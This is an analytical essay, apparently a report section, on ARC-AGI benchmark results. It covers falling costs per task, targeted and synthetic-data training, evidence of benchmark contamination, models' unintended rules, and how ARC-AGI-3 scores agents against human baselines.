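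Wages are also a strange unit, because the same person solving a puzzle with the same effort is paid very different amounts in a rich country and a poor one. Energy avoids that problem. The survey estimates that a brain running on 20 watts for two minutes uses 2,400 joules, and claims that AI systems need a million to ten million times more. Even the lower figure would be about 670 kilowatt-hours per puzzle, which would cost tens of dollars at ordinary electricity prices. No company could sell answers for $0.17 if each one used that much electricity, so the claim can't hold for the cheaper models, though it may be closer to the truth for o3-preview.

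Neither comparison includes preparation. The human price leaves out childhood and schooling, and the machine price leaves out the cost of training the model.

### How fast the price fell

ARC Prize predicted in December 2024 that cost and performance would improve quickly, perhaps within months. Ord expected this to take longer. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, and that computation becomes 1.4 times cheaper each year. Ord combined these estimates to get a fourfold fall in costs each year, approximately, so a thousandfold fall would take about five years. His best guess was that AI systems would score above 88% at human-level cost in less than six years.

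By February 2026, about thirteen months after the o3 result, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 93.0% for $1.88 per task, according to the survey. That cost is below Ord's price for a person.

The best-known figure for the fall in cost per task comes from December 2025. *GPT-5.2*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), quotes a statement in which ARC Prize compared o3-preview, which scored 88% at an estimated $4,500 per task, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5% at $11.64. ARC Prize called this an efficiency improvement of about 390 times in one year. That figure depends on the stand-in price for o3-preview. At the March price, which ARC Prize had replaced only a day or so earlier, the improvement would have been about 2,900 times.

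*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* attributes most of the improvement to running fewer attempts in parallel, and denies that it reflects an algorithmic breakthrough. The token counts support the first claim but not the second. GPT-5.2 Pro costs $168 per million output tokens, so $11.64 buys at most about 69,000 tokens, little more than o3-preview used in a single attempt. OpenAI may run several attempts for each answer and charge for them through the token price, which is twelve times that of ordinary GPT-5.2. Even then, the total would be about a seventieth of what o3-preview used.

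Fewer attempts can't explain the higher score, however, because o3-preview scored 12 points lower when it made six attempts instead of 1,024. A model that scores higher with far fewer attempts must be getting more from each one.

Comparing costs at equal scores avoids most of this difficulty. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) notes that Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at $0.493 per task, practically the same score as o3-preview's six-sample run. It compares this cost with the March estimate of $200 per task for o3-preview, which implies a 400-fold fall. With the later estimate of $27, the fall is about 54-fold in eleven months. Making one attempt instead of six would explain a factor of six at most, which leaves roughly a factor of nine to other causes.

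Solvers that independent developers built around commercial models also became cheaper. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes one that generates candidate solutions, tests them on the example grids and revises the best. The 2024 version wrote its candidates in Python and scored 53.6% at about $29 per task. The 2025 version used a newer model, wrote them in plain English and scored 79.6% at $8.42. These costs are also approximate. The paper lists a rival system by Pang at 77.1% and $2.56 per task, while *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* gives $3.97 for the same score.

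### The latest scores

ARC Prize's *Results* lists five models released in October and November 2026 that each scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The identical scores suggest a ceiling in the test more than a coincidence. The list doesn't include costs, so the most recent costs per task are the survey's figures from early 2026.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $27 (estimate) |
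| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 (estimate) |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | $7.17 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | Slightly more than earlier leaders |
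| October–November 2026 | GPT-6.2; Claude Fable 5.2; Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen | 98.5% | Not listed |

The entry for Claude Opus 5 follows the wording of ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Token prices roughly indicate how much costs now differ among models with the same score. AnotherWrapper, a website that compiles benchmark results and prices, lists GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both at 98.5%, with prices of $50 and $3.75 per million output tokens, respectively. The two models may use different numbers of tokens, so the gap in cost per task could be smaller or larger than the thirteenfold gap in price. High costs now occur on the newest version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, where Astra's two runs cost $26,098 and $18,817, according to R&D World.

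A system may also solve ARC-AGI-1 tasks cheaply because it has practiced on thousands of similar puzzles, as with System B in the earlier example, and cost per task can't show whether that is the reason.

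## Novelty, targeted training and the rise of scores on ARC-AGI-2

A correct answer to an ARC puzzle can come from any of four sources, and a score lumps them together.

| Source of the answer | What the system met before the test | Does keeping the test tasks secret prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing test items | The hidden puzzle itself, or its answer | Yes, unless tasks leak |
| Training on the public tasks | Puzzles that the foundation has published | No |
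| Training on synthetic imitations | Puzzles in ARC's style that people or programs have made up, in any quantity | No |
| General ability | Text, code, mathematics and so on, but no practice on grid puzzles | No, nor should it |

Training on the public tasks and training on imitations are both targeted training. A model can also use several of these sources on the same puzzle, so outside observers can't easily tell them apart.

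Keeping tasks secret protects well, but not perfectly, against memorization. The contests from 2020 to 2024 all used the same 100 private tasks, and *ARC-AGI-2* estimates that about 10,000 scores on them became known. Entrants who changed one part of a program and watched the score could learn something about the hidden tasks without seeing any of them. These leaks can explain little of the scores on the second version, because that version has its own evaluation sets.

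### How practice can use up the novelty

Suppose a laboratory wants a model to do well on hidden ARC puzzles. It uses a program or another language model to write thousands of new rules as short pieces of code, then runs each one on made-up grids to produce examples. The model attempts every puzzle many times. Checking the attempts takes almost no effort, because the code that made the puzzle also produces the right answer. The laboratory then retrains the model on the successful attempts and repeats the process with harder rules.

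Researchers have published the parts of this loop. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) lists several puzzle generators, including RE-ARC, which makes new examples for all 400 original training tasks, and BARC, which has language models invent new tasks based on descriptions of existing ones. SOAR, which took second place among the papers submitted to the 2025 contest, supplies the rest of the loop. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, it improves a language model by training it on the record of the model's own searches for solutions.

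Mondorf and colleagues' own generator builds each rule from a layout (such as a hollow rectangle with markers around it), a selector (such as the objects inside the rectangle) and an action (such as colouring them green). If there were 50 layouts, 40 selectors and 50 actions, for example, they could combine into up to 100,000 rules. The team checked that its generator could express every task in ConceptARC, an earlier collection of hand-designed ARC-style puzzles. The team knew those tasks when it built the generator, so this is less impressive than predicting them would have been, but it suggests that a modest set of components can produce a wide range of puzzles.

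After enough rounds, a hidden puzzle may still have a rule that was absent from the model's training, but the model will have trained on similar rules. If the hidden rule is that colour falls until it hits a bar, for example, the model will have trained on puzzles where colour rises to a bar, slides sideways, or falls and stops one cell short. Solving the hidden puzzle then requires little beyond what the model has already learned, so the generalization difficulty in Chollet's formula is close to 0, as it was for System B.

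This kind of coverage isn't automatic, though. Mondorf and colleagues also trained two small networks from scratch on puzzles from their generator. The networks got 17.6% and 7.4% of the test grids right, while the best general-purpose model in the study got 63.5%.

Covering the possible rules in training also gets harder as rules combine more operations. With 200 basic operations, there are 40,000 ordered pairs and eight million ordered triples. A model that handles triples it never practised must have learned something about combining operations, and that is generalization, even if the training was aimed at ARC. So there is no sharp distinction between targeted training and general ability, and a model trained for ARC can gain some general ability.

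### The dispute over o3's training

OpenAI told ARC Prize in December 2024 that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set (300 tasks). ARC Prize disclosed this in the first sentence of its report. In its April 2025 follow-up, ARC Prize described the training data as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". If that meant all 800 public tasks, the model must have trained on at least 200 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, and its 91.5% on that set would mean little. The 87.5% score was on the semi-private tasks, which neither description includes.

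Many people learned about the training only after they had heard the score. Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, complained that an average listener to OpenAI's presentation may have thought the model had seen only a few sample items before the test, as a person would. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who studies abstraction and analogy, had a more basic objection. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes her view that a solver "should not need much specific 'training'", whether on the domain or on the individual task. Such training defeats the purpose of the test if it is supposed to measure how a system copes with unfamiliar problems. A forum post, *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(*, went further, though it conceded that the rules allowed OpenAI to use the data.

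The usual reply is that training sets are meant for training. Chollet's team designed the public tasks to teach core knowledge, and *ARC-AGI-2* describes the second version's training set as a repository of tasks "intended for model training". Each hidden task has its own rule, so practising on 300 others can't supply the answers. OpenAI staff also denied fine-tuning o3 for ARC, according to the same forum post. *PotARCin* cites a report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was trained on ARC-AGI-1 training data too, and considers similar exposure likely for other leading models.

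This reply establishes that OpenAI didn't break the rules, but nobody has measured how much training on ARC tasks helped. ARC Prize wrote in December 2024 that it had not yet tested a version of the model without ARC training. The o3 that OpenAI later released had no direct training on ARC, but it also differed from o3-preview in several other ways, any of which could account for its lower score. To isolate the effect of the 300 tasks, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the tasks and one without, and give both the same budget.

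The released o3 had no direct training on ARC and scored 53% at medium effort, compared with GPT-4o's 5%. At least 48 of the 82.5 points between GPT-4o and o3-preview's best result were therefore possible without direct training. Indirect exposure may account for some of those 48 points, but 300 practice puzzles are still unlikely to have produced most of o3-preview's gain.

### What makes ARC-AGI-2 harder

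ARC-AGI-1 had a weakness that made targeted training easier. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, most of its tasks need only one or two reasoning steps, and their transformations follow statistical regularities. A set of common operations is therefore enough to solve many of the tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers kept the grids of coloured cells but wrote rules with more parts.

Many of the new tasks apply several rules at once. In one, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, rescales the coloured shapes and fits each into the hole that matches it. Others require a sequence of dependent steps, such as placing objects one after another when each position depends on the last. In some tasks, the rule depends on context, such as when shapes pile up on the left or the right according to the colour of their outline. Some tasks contain a key, such as rectangles with different numbers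 of holes that show what colour to give any shape with the same number of holes.

The falling-colour puzzle would start to look like an ARC-AGI-2 task if the colours fell towards grey bars but rose towards blue ones, and each colour changed on landing according to a key in the corner. Ordinary people can still solve such tasks, but they have to stop and think.

Scores collapsed at first. *ARC-AGI-2* lists these results on the semi-private sets in May 2025:

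| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium effort) | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| The ARChitects, winners of the 2024 contest | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| icecuber, winner of the 2020 contest | 17.0% | 1.6% |

The foundation treats anything below 5% as noise. The ARChitects' system was built specifically for ARC, unlike the released o3. Yet the two had similar scores on the first version and fell to similarly low scores on the second. The fall therefore doesn't show that targeted training was responsible for the earlier scores. Neither system had learned enough to handle rules with several interacting parts.

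### Synthetic data, test-time training and refinement loops

The 2025 contest gave each entry 12 hours to solve 240 tasks, an average of three minutes each. A team called NVARC won with 24.03% on the private set, at about $0.20 per task. *ARC Prize 2025* describes NVARC's entry as extending the ARChitects' 2024 system and making heavy use of synthetic data.

Such a system learns in two stages. Before the contest, the developers train a model on a large stock of artificial puzzles. During the contest, the system trains the model further on the examples in each hidden puzzle, which is called test-time training. It commonly hides the output of one example, trains the model to predict it from the others, and repeats this on rotated and recoloured copies.

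NVARC's 24% came from both stages, which Chollet's definition treats differently. The first stage adds to what the system knows before it sees the puzzle. The second uses only the examples that every solver receives, so it counts as learning something new from very little.

*ARC Prize 2025* classes test-time training as a kind of refinement loop, which it calls the defining theme of that year. A refinement loop produces a candidate solution, gets feedback on it and uses the feedback to make a better one. ARC puzzles suit this method because their examples provide the feedback. A correct rule must turn every example input into the right output, so the system can reject a rule that fails on any example before submitting an answer. A rule that passes this test may still be wrong, since several rules may fit the examples.

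The company Poetiq built such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model alone scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per task, and with Poetiq's software it scored 54% at $31. The 23-point gain raised the cost per task 38-fold, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase in cost. Poetiq reported comparable gains with Claude Opus 4.5 at roughly twice the price. The loop can be added to an existing model without retraining it, so this gain did not come from targeted training, although the foundation notes that the underlying model still needs enough knowledge of the domain.

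The companies' own models soon overtook these results.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (medium effort) | 3.0% | $2.52 |
| November 2025 | NVARC (private set) | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | |

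Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from noise level to over 90% in fourteen months, whereas the first version had remained unsolved for five years. *ARC Prize 2025* had predicted that companies would build general refinement methods into their products, and such methods may explain part of the rise.

### Gemini 3 and the colour code

The foundation gives language models the grids as rows of digits, with a prompt that mentions neither ARC nor colours. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation's staff found reasoning in which the model called the digit 3 green and the digit 6 magenta, the colours that ARC's own displays use for them.

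The foundation concluded that ARC data was represented in the model well enough for it to recognize the format from the digits alone, and argued that ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 were now subject to a new kind of overfitting. A reasoning model trained on plenty of public material can adapt to hidden tasks it has never seen if they closely resemble that material. The foundation couldn't tell whether this had happened accidentally or intentionally, or how much it had raised the scores.

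The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, because someone who knew ARC's ten colours but guessed which digit stood for each would get both of these right only once in 90 tries. It also doesn't come from the standard codes for coloured text on a computer terminal, where 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

But a model could have learned the colour code without being trained to solve the puzzles. Since 2019, researchers have published code that draws ARC grids, along with papers and blog posts that refer to the colours in particular tasks. A model trained on this material would learn that 3 is green. The trace is therefore strong evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but weak evidence about what kind of training Google gave it or how many points that training added to its score.

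An experiment by Mitchell's group gets closer to a number. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&" and gave the public evaluation tasks to GPT-5.2 at medium effort. The puzzles were otherwise identical. They ran each condition twice:

| Tasks | With digits | With symbols |
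|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

On average, the model lost about a sixth of its score on the first version and a third on the second. Beger and colleagues attribute the loss to training on ARC tasks in their usual form. That is plausible, but language models are also trained on far more grids of digits than grids of punctuation, in spreadsheets and mathematics as well as in ARC, and may process grids of digits better for that reason. Shuffling the digits, so that 3 stood for magenta and 6 for green, would change ARC's usual color code while keeping the familiar format. The experiment was preliminary and did not include this control.

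The loss could also understate what targeted training contributed. A model that had practised thousands of synthetic puzzles might keep most of its skill when the symbols change, because the operations stay the same.

### Right answers and unintended rules

The symbol experiment grew out of a larger study, in which Beger and colleagues asked whether models that produce the right grid have also found the right rule. They tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, which covers 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The models had one attempt at each puzzle and had to return both a grid and a rule in plain English. The researchers classified the rules by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong.

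In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them by size and return the second smallest. This fits the examples and happens to give the right answer, but it treats the digits as quantities when they are arbitrary labels for colours.

| Test-taker | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
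|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

The models in this comparison received the grids as text, worked at medium effort and could run Python code. The people saw images.

The human figure makes people look slightly better than they were, because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. The gap is still substantial among classifiable rules, where about 10% of the human ones were unintended or wrong, compared with 25% for the three models together. Nobody has tested whether people would use similar shortcuts if they saw digits instead of colours. Beger and colleagues reply that claims about humanlike reasoning in models are based on this digit format, so shortcuts in it matter regardless of what people would do.

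A model's stated rule might also differ from the process that produced its grid. The researchers checked a sample and found that the grid matched the rule in over 90% of cases, so the rules seem to be a reasonable guide to that process.

Scores can also understate how well a model understands the puzzles. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but got only 29.2% of the grids right, so it had often understood a puzzle but failed to draw the answer.

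*PotARCin*, also from Mitchell's group, tests newer models on the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. A model has to solve each puzzle and also use its rule in five other ways: write it as a program, judge whether examples follow it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced the right grid on 63% to 89% of the tasks but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new handmade tasks, they passed all five extra tests on 1% to 8%.

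Those drops overstate how often the models fail to carry a rule over to a new use, because anyone who must succeed five times in a row will fail more often than someone who must succeed once. To separate the two effects, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had already passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five tests of different kinds, and in 20.2% of trials with five tests of the same kind. Most of those failures therefore came from unreliability, and only a few from an inability to apply the rule in a new way. The study also ran most models at low reasoning effort and has no human results for the five extra tests, so it can't show how far the models fall short of people.

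It does show that models with similar scores can differ in how well they understand the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced about the same number of correct grids, but the share of tasks on which Gemini passed all five extra tests was 20.6 percentage points higher than Claude's. Kimi K2.5, which produced the fewest correct grids of the five models, roughly matched Claude on the extra tests.

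Mondorf and colleagues tested consistency more simply, by giving models ten test grids for each rule instead of the usual one or two. They used their generator to create 1,600 new puzzles, reviewed them all by hand and tested eight models whose parameters are public. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the tasks. The two figures would be the same if a model always solved either all of a task's grids or none of them, whereas an independent 63.5% chance on each grid would give ten correct answers on only about 1% of tasks. The models fell between these extremes, applying some rules reliably and many others inconsistently.

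The team also found that the models' internal representations of puzzles clustered by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, even when the puzzles looked very different. This counts against the idea that the models only match surface patterns. But we would expect the same clustering in a model that had practised a stock of standard operations, so we can't tell from it where the abstractions came from.

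### How much a high score loses

Targeted training barely weakens a high score as evidence that a model can solve puzzles of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol's 92.5% would be hard to reach by memorizing or by luck. If the model uses a shortcut, the shortcut is at least useful, because it gives the right grid on that many varied tasks.

The score loses much more value as evidence of skill-acquisition efficiency. The published results don't include how much ARC training each model had, so two models that score 90% could differ as much as Systems A and B did. The released o3 provided a rough floor for ARC-AGI-1 because OpenAI said what it had left out of the training. A similar check on the 2026 scores would need a leading model with very little exposure to the format, which would be hard to build after seven years of public puzzles.

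Someone who believes that AGI is close can answer that the speed of the rise matters more than its cause. *ARC Prize 2025* holds that reasoning systems can reliably automate any field where the model has enough knowledge and can check its answers. If a company can raise scores on an unfamiliar kind of problem from 3% to over 90% in little more than a year, the economic consequences could be enormous. But part of that achievement belongs to the people who choose the problem, collect the practice material and build the checker. Chollet meant his test to show what a system does when nobody has prepared it, and it shows this best when a new format first appears, before anyone can train for it.

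## What "human level" means, and how ARC-AGI-3 scores it

The ARC Prize Foundation replaced static grid puzzles with games in ARC-AGI-3. An answer to a grid puzzle is either right or wrong, but players can take different numbers of moves to win the same game, so the foundation compares the number of moves a system makes with the number that people needed. It treats a score of 100% as human level, so the meaning of the score depends on which people it chose for the comparison.

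### Learning a game from nothing

On each turn, the player sees the 64 by 64 grid and answers with one key press, undo or click. Nothing moves while the player thinks, because the designers wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes.

A hypothetical game shows a white block, a striped tile, a doorway and two L-shaped figures, one of them upside down. The player tries each key and finds that four of them move the block. Moving the block onto the striped tile rotates one figure 90 degrees. The doorway opens only when the figures match, which takes two visits to the tile. Going through the doorway ends the level. The next level adds a second tile that changes a figure's colour.

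The foundation built its games around four abilities, described in *ARC-AGI-3*. Exploration is pressing keys to see what happens, and modelling is working out that the tile turns the figure. Goal-setting is guessing, without being told, that the figures have to match. Planning and execution means choosing a route over the tile to the door, and changing it if the guess is wrong. The older puzzles mostly tested modelling, because the worked examples supplied all the information and the goal was always to produce the output grid.

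### Why the hidden games differ from the public ones

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. That is more than four hidden games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one.

In the earlier versions, the public tasks closely resembled the hidden ones, which made targeted training more effective. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics. It presents the public games as a demonstration of the format and excludes scores on them from its official leaderboard.

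The designers also tried to avoid any likeness to existing video games. Each game's public name is only a four-character code, such as ls20, because a descriptive name could give away the goal.

The designers also tried to limit lucky guesses. They ran programs that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps, and aimed for games in which random play would solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. They allowed a higher rate on first levels, which serve as tutorials. For example, random play beats the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries.

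These measures make practice on the public games less useful, but they don't stop a company from training a model on its own games. A game program can detect a win, so the method for mass-producing practice puzzles could work for games too. The foundation calls such training domain-specific overfitting and wants its leaderboard to discount it "to the extent possible". But testing a model through its maker's interface doesn't show how the maker trained it.

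### From moves to a score

The foundation calls its score RHAE (Relative Human Action Efficiency). Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so reasoning between moves doesn't lower a system's score, however long it takes.

The calculation starts with a single level. If the human baseline is *h* actions and the system completes the level in *a* actions, its level score is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

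up to a maximum of 1.15. A level that the system doesn't complete scores zero.

The level scores then go into a weighted average. Level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on, because later levels require the player to combine what the earlier ones taught. For a game with *n* levels, of which the system completes the first *k*, the game score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{1+2+\dots+n},\ \frac{1\cdot S_1+2\cdot S_2+\dots+n\cdot S_n}{1+2+\dots+n}\right)$$

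The first term is a cap that prevents a system from making up for unfinished levels by playing the others very fast. The overall score is the average of the game scores.

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions. An agent takes 10, 10, 20 and 40 actions on the first four levels and fails the fifth.

| Level | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
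| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 15 | 4.00 |

The game score is 4/15, or about 27%. This is below the cap of 10/15, or about 67%, for completing four levels, so the cap has no effect. The agent completed 80% of the levels and would have scored about 37% with the same weights but no squaring.

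The foundation's formula and examples assume five levels, but the foundation requires every game to have at least six, and the public games have between six and ten. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so the last level counts for about 29% of the score, compared with a third in a five-level game.

### What the squaring does

The foundation squares the ratio to penalize brute force. Without squaring, a system that needed twice as many actions as a person would still score 50%, which the foundation considers too generous. In a Hacker News thread, Chollet defended the formula as fairly standard and cited a similar robotics metric that rewards a robot for reaching its destination by a short path.

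momom2, a user of the forum LessWrong, objected that the metric punishes below-human performance quadratically "for no reason" and is informative only close to human level. The first complaint overlooks the foundation's stated reason. The second has more to it, because the score mixes two kinds of weakness. An agent that completes every level of a six-level game with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 29%. The first has learned the whole game slowly and the second has learned half of it well, but their scores are almost the same.

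To save money, the foundation also stops a system once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, since a system that slow would get at most 4% for the level anyway. But a player has to complete each level to reach the next, so the cut-off also removes the later levels, which carry more weight. In the five-level example, suppose an agent needs 60 actions to work out the game on level 2 and plays every other level at the baseline. It would score 87% without the limit and 7% with it. Nobody has published how often this happens.

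### The cap on fast levels

The foundation caps level scores so that a system that finds a shortcut on one level can't distort the score for the whole game. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum as 115%, and so does ARC Prize's scoring documentation. The formula printed in the technical paper is different:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here the limit applies before squaring, so the maximum is 1.15², or about 132%. The stated maximum of 115% follows only if the ratio is squared before the limit applies.

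The difference matters when a player is fast on some levels and slow on others. Suppose a system gets the maximum score on the first four of five levels. With a 115% cap, it can use up to 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game. Under the printed formula, it could use up to 68% more.

Either version contradicts the claim in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that a score of 100% means the AI matched or beat the baseline on every level. That was true while no level could score above 100%. Since April 2026, a system has been able to offset a slow level with fast ones and still score 100% overall.

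### Who the human players were

The baselines come from tests that the ARC Prize Foundation ran at a centre in San Francisco. Its technical paper reports 486 participants, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts. The foundation gives a figure of 458 participants for the dataset it later released, possibly because some sessions were excluded.

The participants were members of the public with a range of jobs and education. Chollet wrote that many were unemployed or underemployed, and contrasted them with the people with doctorates who provide the baseline for many AI benchmarks. Participants received between $115 and $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Staff asked them to wrap up a game after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. They had one attempt at each game, and their only instructions were a list of the available actions and the short prompt that the AI systems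 also receive.

The foundation made two exclusions that probably raised the completion rates. It counted an attempt only if the player made more than 30 actions, which left out people who gave up almost immediately. It also discarded the sessions of a few participants who rushed through many games and abandoned the hard ones, apparently because they had misunderstood the incentives.

Other features of the study probably lowered the results. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, well short of the time limit, so many people who failed had stopped trying. It was sensible for participants to move on from a hard game, since they were offered $5 for each game and had limited time.

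Payment also depended on finishing, not on the number of moves. Some players restarted levels to improve their efficiency, but most had little reason to think for a minute before pressing a key when they could press it and see what happened. A careful person could probably beat the baseline on many levels, so the baseline is also easier for a machine to beat, especially one that reasons at length before each move.

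### What "humans solve 100%" means

The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished it, and it revised or dropped the others. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true by construction. It shows that the games are possible for people without training, but not how well a typical person does.

Requiring two of ten testers to finish a game is also a low bar. If only one person in ten could finish a game, about a quarter of random ten-person groups would still include at least two people who could. The designers tested hundreds of candidate games, so a few very hard ones could have passed.

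ARC Prize's published human results for the public games vary widely. All ten testers who tried r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. Across the 25 games, 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended in a complete solution. In 15 of the games, fewer than half the players finished.

Human performance on a game called ka59 varies widely depending on how it is measured. Of its ten players, three completed all seven levels, one completed six, one completed five, two completed only the first, and three completed none. The game counts as solvable by humans, though only 30% of its players finished it. Even if every player had matched the baseline on each level they completed, their average score would have been 44%.

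ARC Prize wrote in its launch announcement, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The first figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the second is a score for efficient play. The Decoder warned at the time that people and machines were not on the same scale. Some commentators missed the distinction, including Alberto, who wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%.

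momom2 called the contrast in the headline "basically p-hacking", a term for adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. That goes too far, because the foundation disclosed its selection rule, and choosing tasks that people can do is the whole idea of the benchmark. But the line did invite readers to assume that an ordinary person would score 100%.

### From the second-best tester to the median finisher

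At the launch in March 2026, the baseline for each level was the second-best result among the testers. The foundation left out the best result in case it was a fluke. It soon found two problems. In at least one game, an early choice made blindly could rule out the shortest solution, so the second-best result partly reflected luck. Also, because no level could score above 100%, someone who fell short of the baseline on one level would score less than 100% overall, even if they beat it by a wide margin on every other level.

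In April, ARC Prize changed the human baseline from the second-best tester's result to the median and raised the cap on level scores to 115%. It said the two changes together moved scores by half a percentage point, for people as well as AI. That is plausible for AI systems that scored below 1%, but hard to believe for people. If the second-best tester finished a level in 30 actions and the median tester took 40, the median tester's score on that level rose from 56% to 100%.

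ARC Prize describes the new baseline as the "median player", but the median is taken only among players who completed the level. When the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two. If five of ten testers complete a level, the baseline is the third-best result of the ten. On a level with only two or three finishers, the median is still the second-best result, so the change made no difference. This applies to the last level of five of the 25 public games.

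The median finisher is thus a fairly strong player on hard levels and an ordinary one on easy levels that almost everyone completes.

### How the average person does

OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The company had an interest in a low figure, since it published the estimate in a post arguing that the official test conditions understated its model's ability. But the figure is consistent with the completion rate of 42%, because people who finish often take more actions than the baseline, while people who don't finish still get some credit. momom2 made a rougher estimate of 40% to 80% from the graphs in the technical paper, with help from Claude. The average is probably lower on the hidden games, since the foundation made them harder for people too.

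Human results on the older versions show a similar gap between what at least one person can solve and what people solve on average. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough independent study of ARC-AGI-1. It recruited 1,729 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave most of them five puzzles each from the 800 public ones. An earlier study put human accuracy at 83.8%, but it used only 40 of the easier training tasks.

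With three attempts per puzzle, people solved 76.2% of the training tasks and 64.2% of the evaluation tasks on average. With two attempts, the number the foundation now allows, they solved 60.2% of the evaluation tasks. About a quarter of the participants in the evaluation study dropped out early. The three-attempt average for the evaluation tasks would be 55.9% if they had failed their remaining puzzles and 68.9% if they had solved them.

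At least one person solved 790 of the 800 puzzles. Only about ten people tried each puzzle, so the remaining 10 puzzles may also be solvable. About a third of the participants solved every evaluation task they saw, while a sixth solved none.

The foundation used the same two-solver rule for ARC-AGI-2 that it later used for the games. *ARC-AGI-2* reports that the foundation tested 1,417 candidate tasks, with an average of nine or ten people attempting each. The foundation's web page for ARC-AGI-2 puts average human performance at 60%, but it is unclear which tasks this figure covers.

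| Version | Share that at least one or two people solved | Average person |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation tasks | 98.8% (at least one person, three attempts) | 60.2% with two attempts, 64.2% with three |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% (at least two people, by selection) | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | 100% (at least two people, by selection) | 48% (RHAE, OpenAI's estimate) |

The averages in the table are not directly comparable because the first two count correct answers, while the third also reflects efficiency. The participants also had different incentives. LeGris and colleagues paid $10 for taking part, plus a possible $1 bonus, while the foundation paid $5 for each success.

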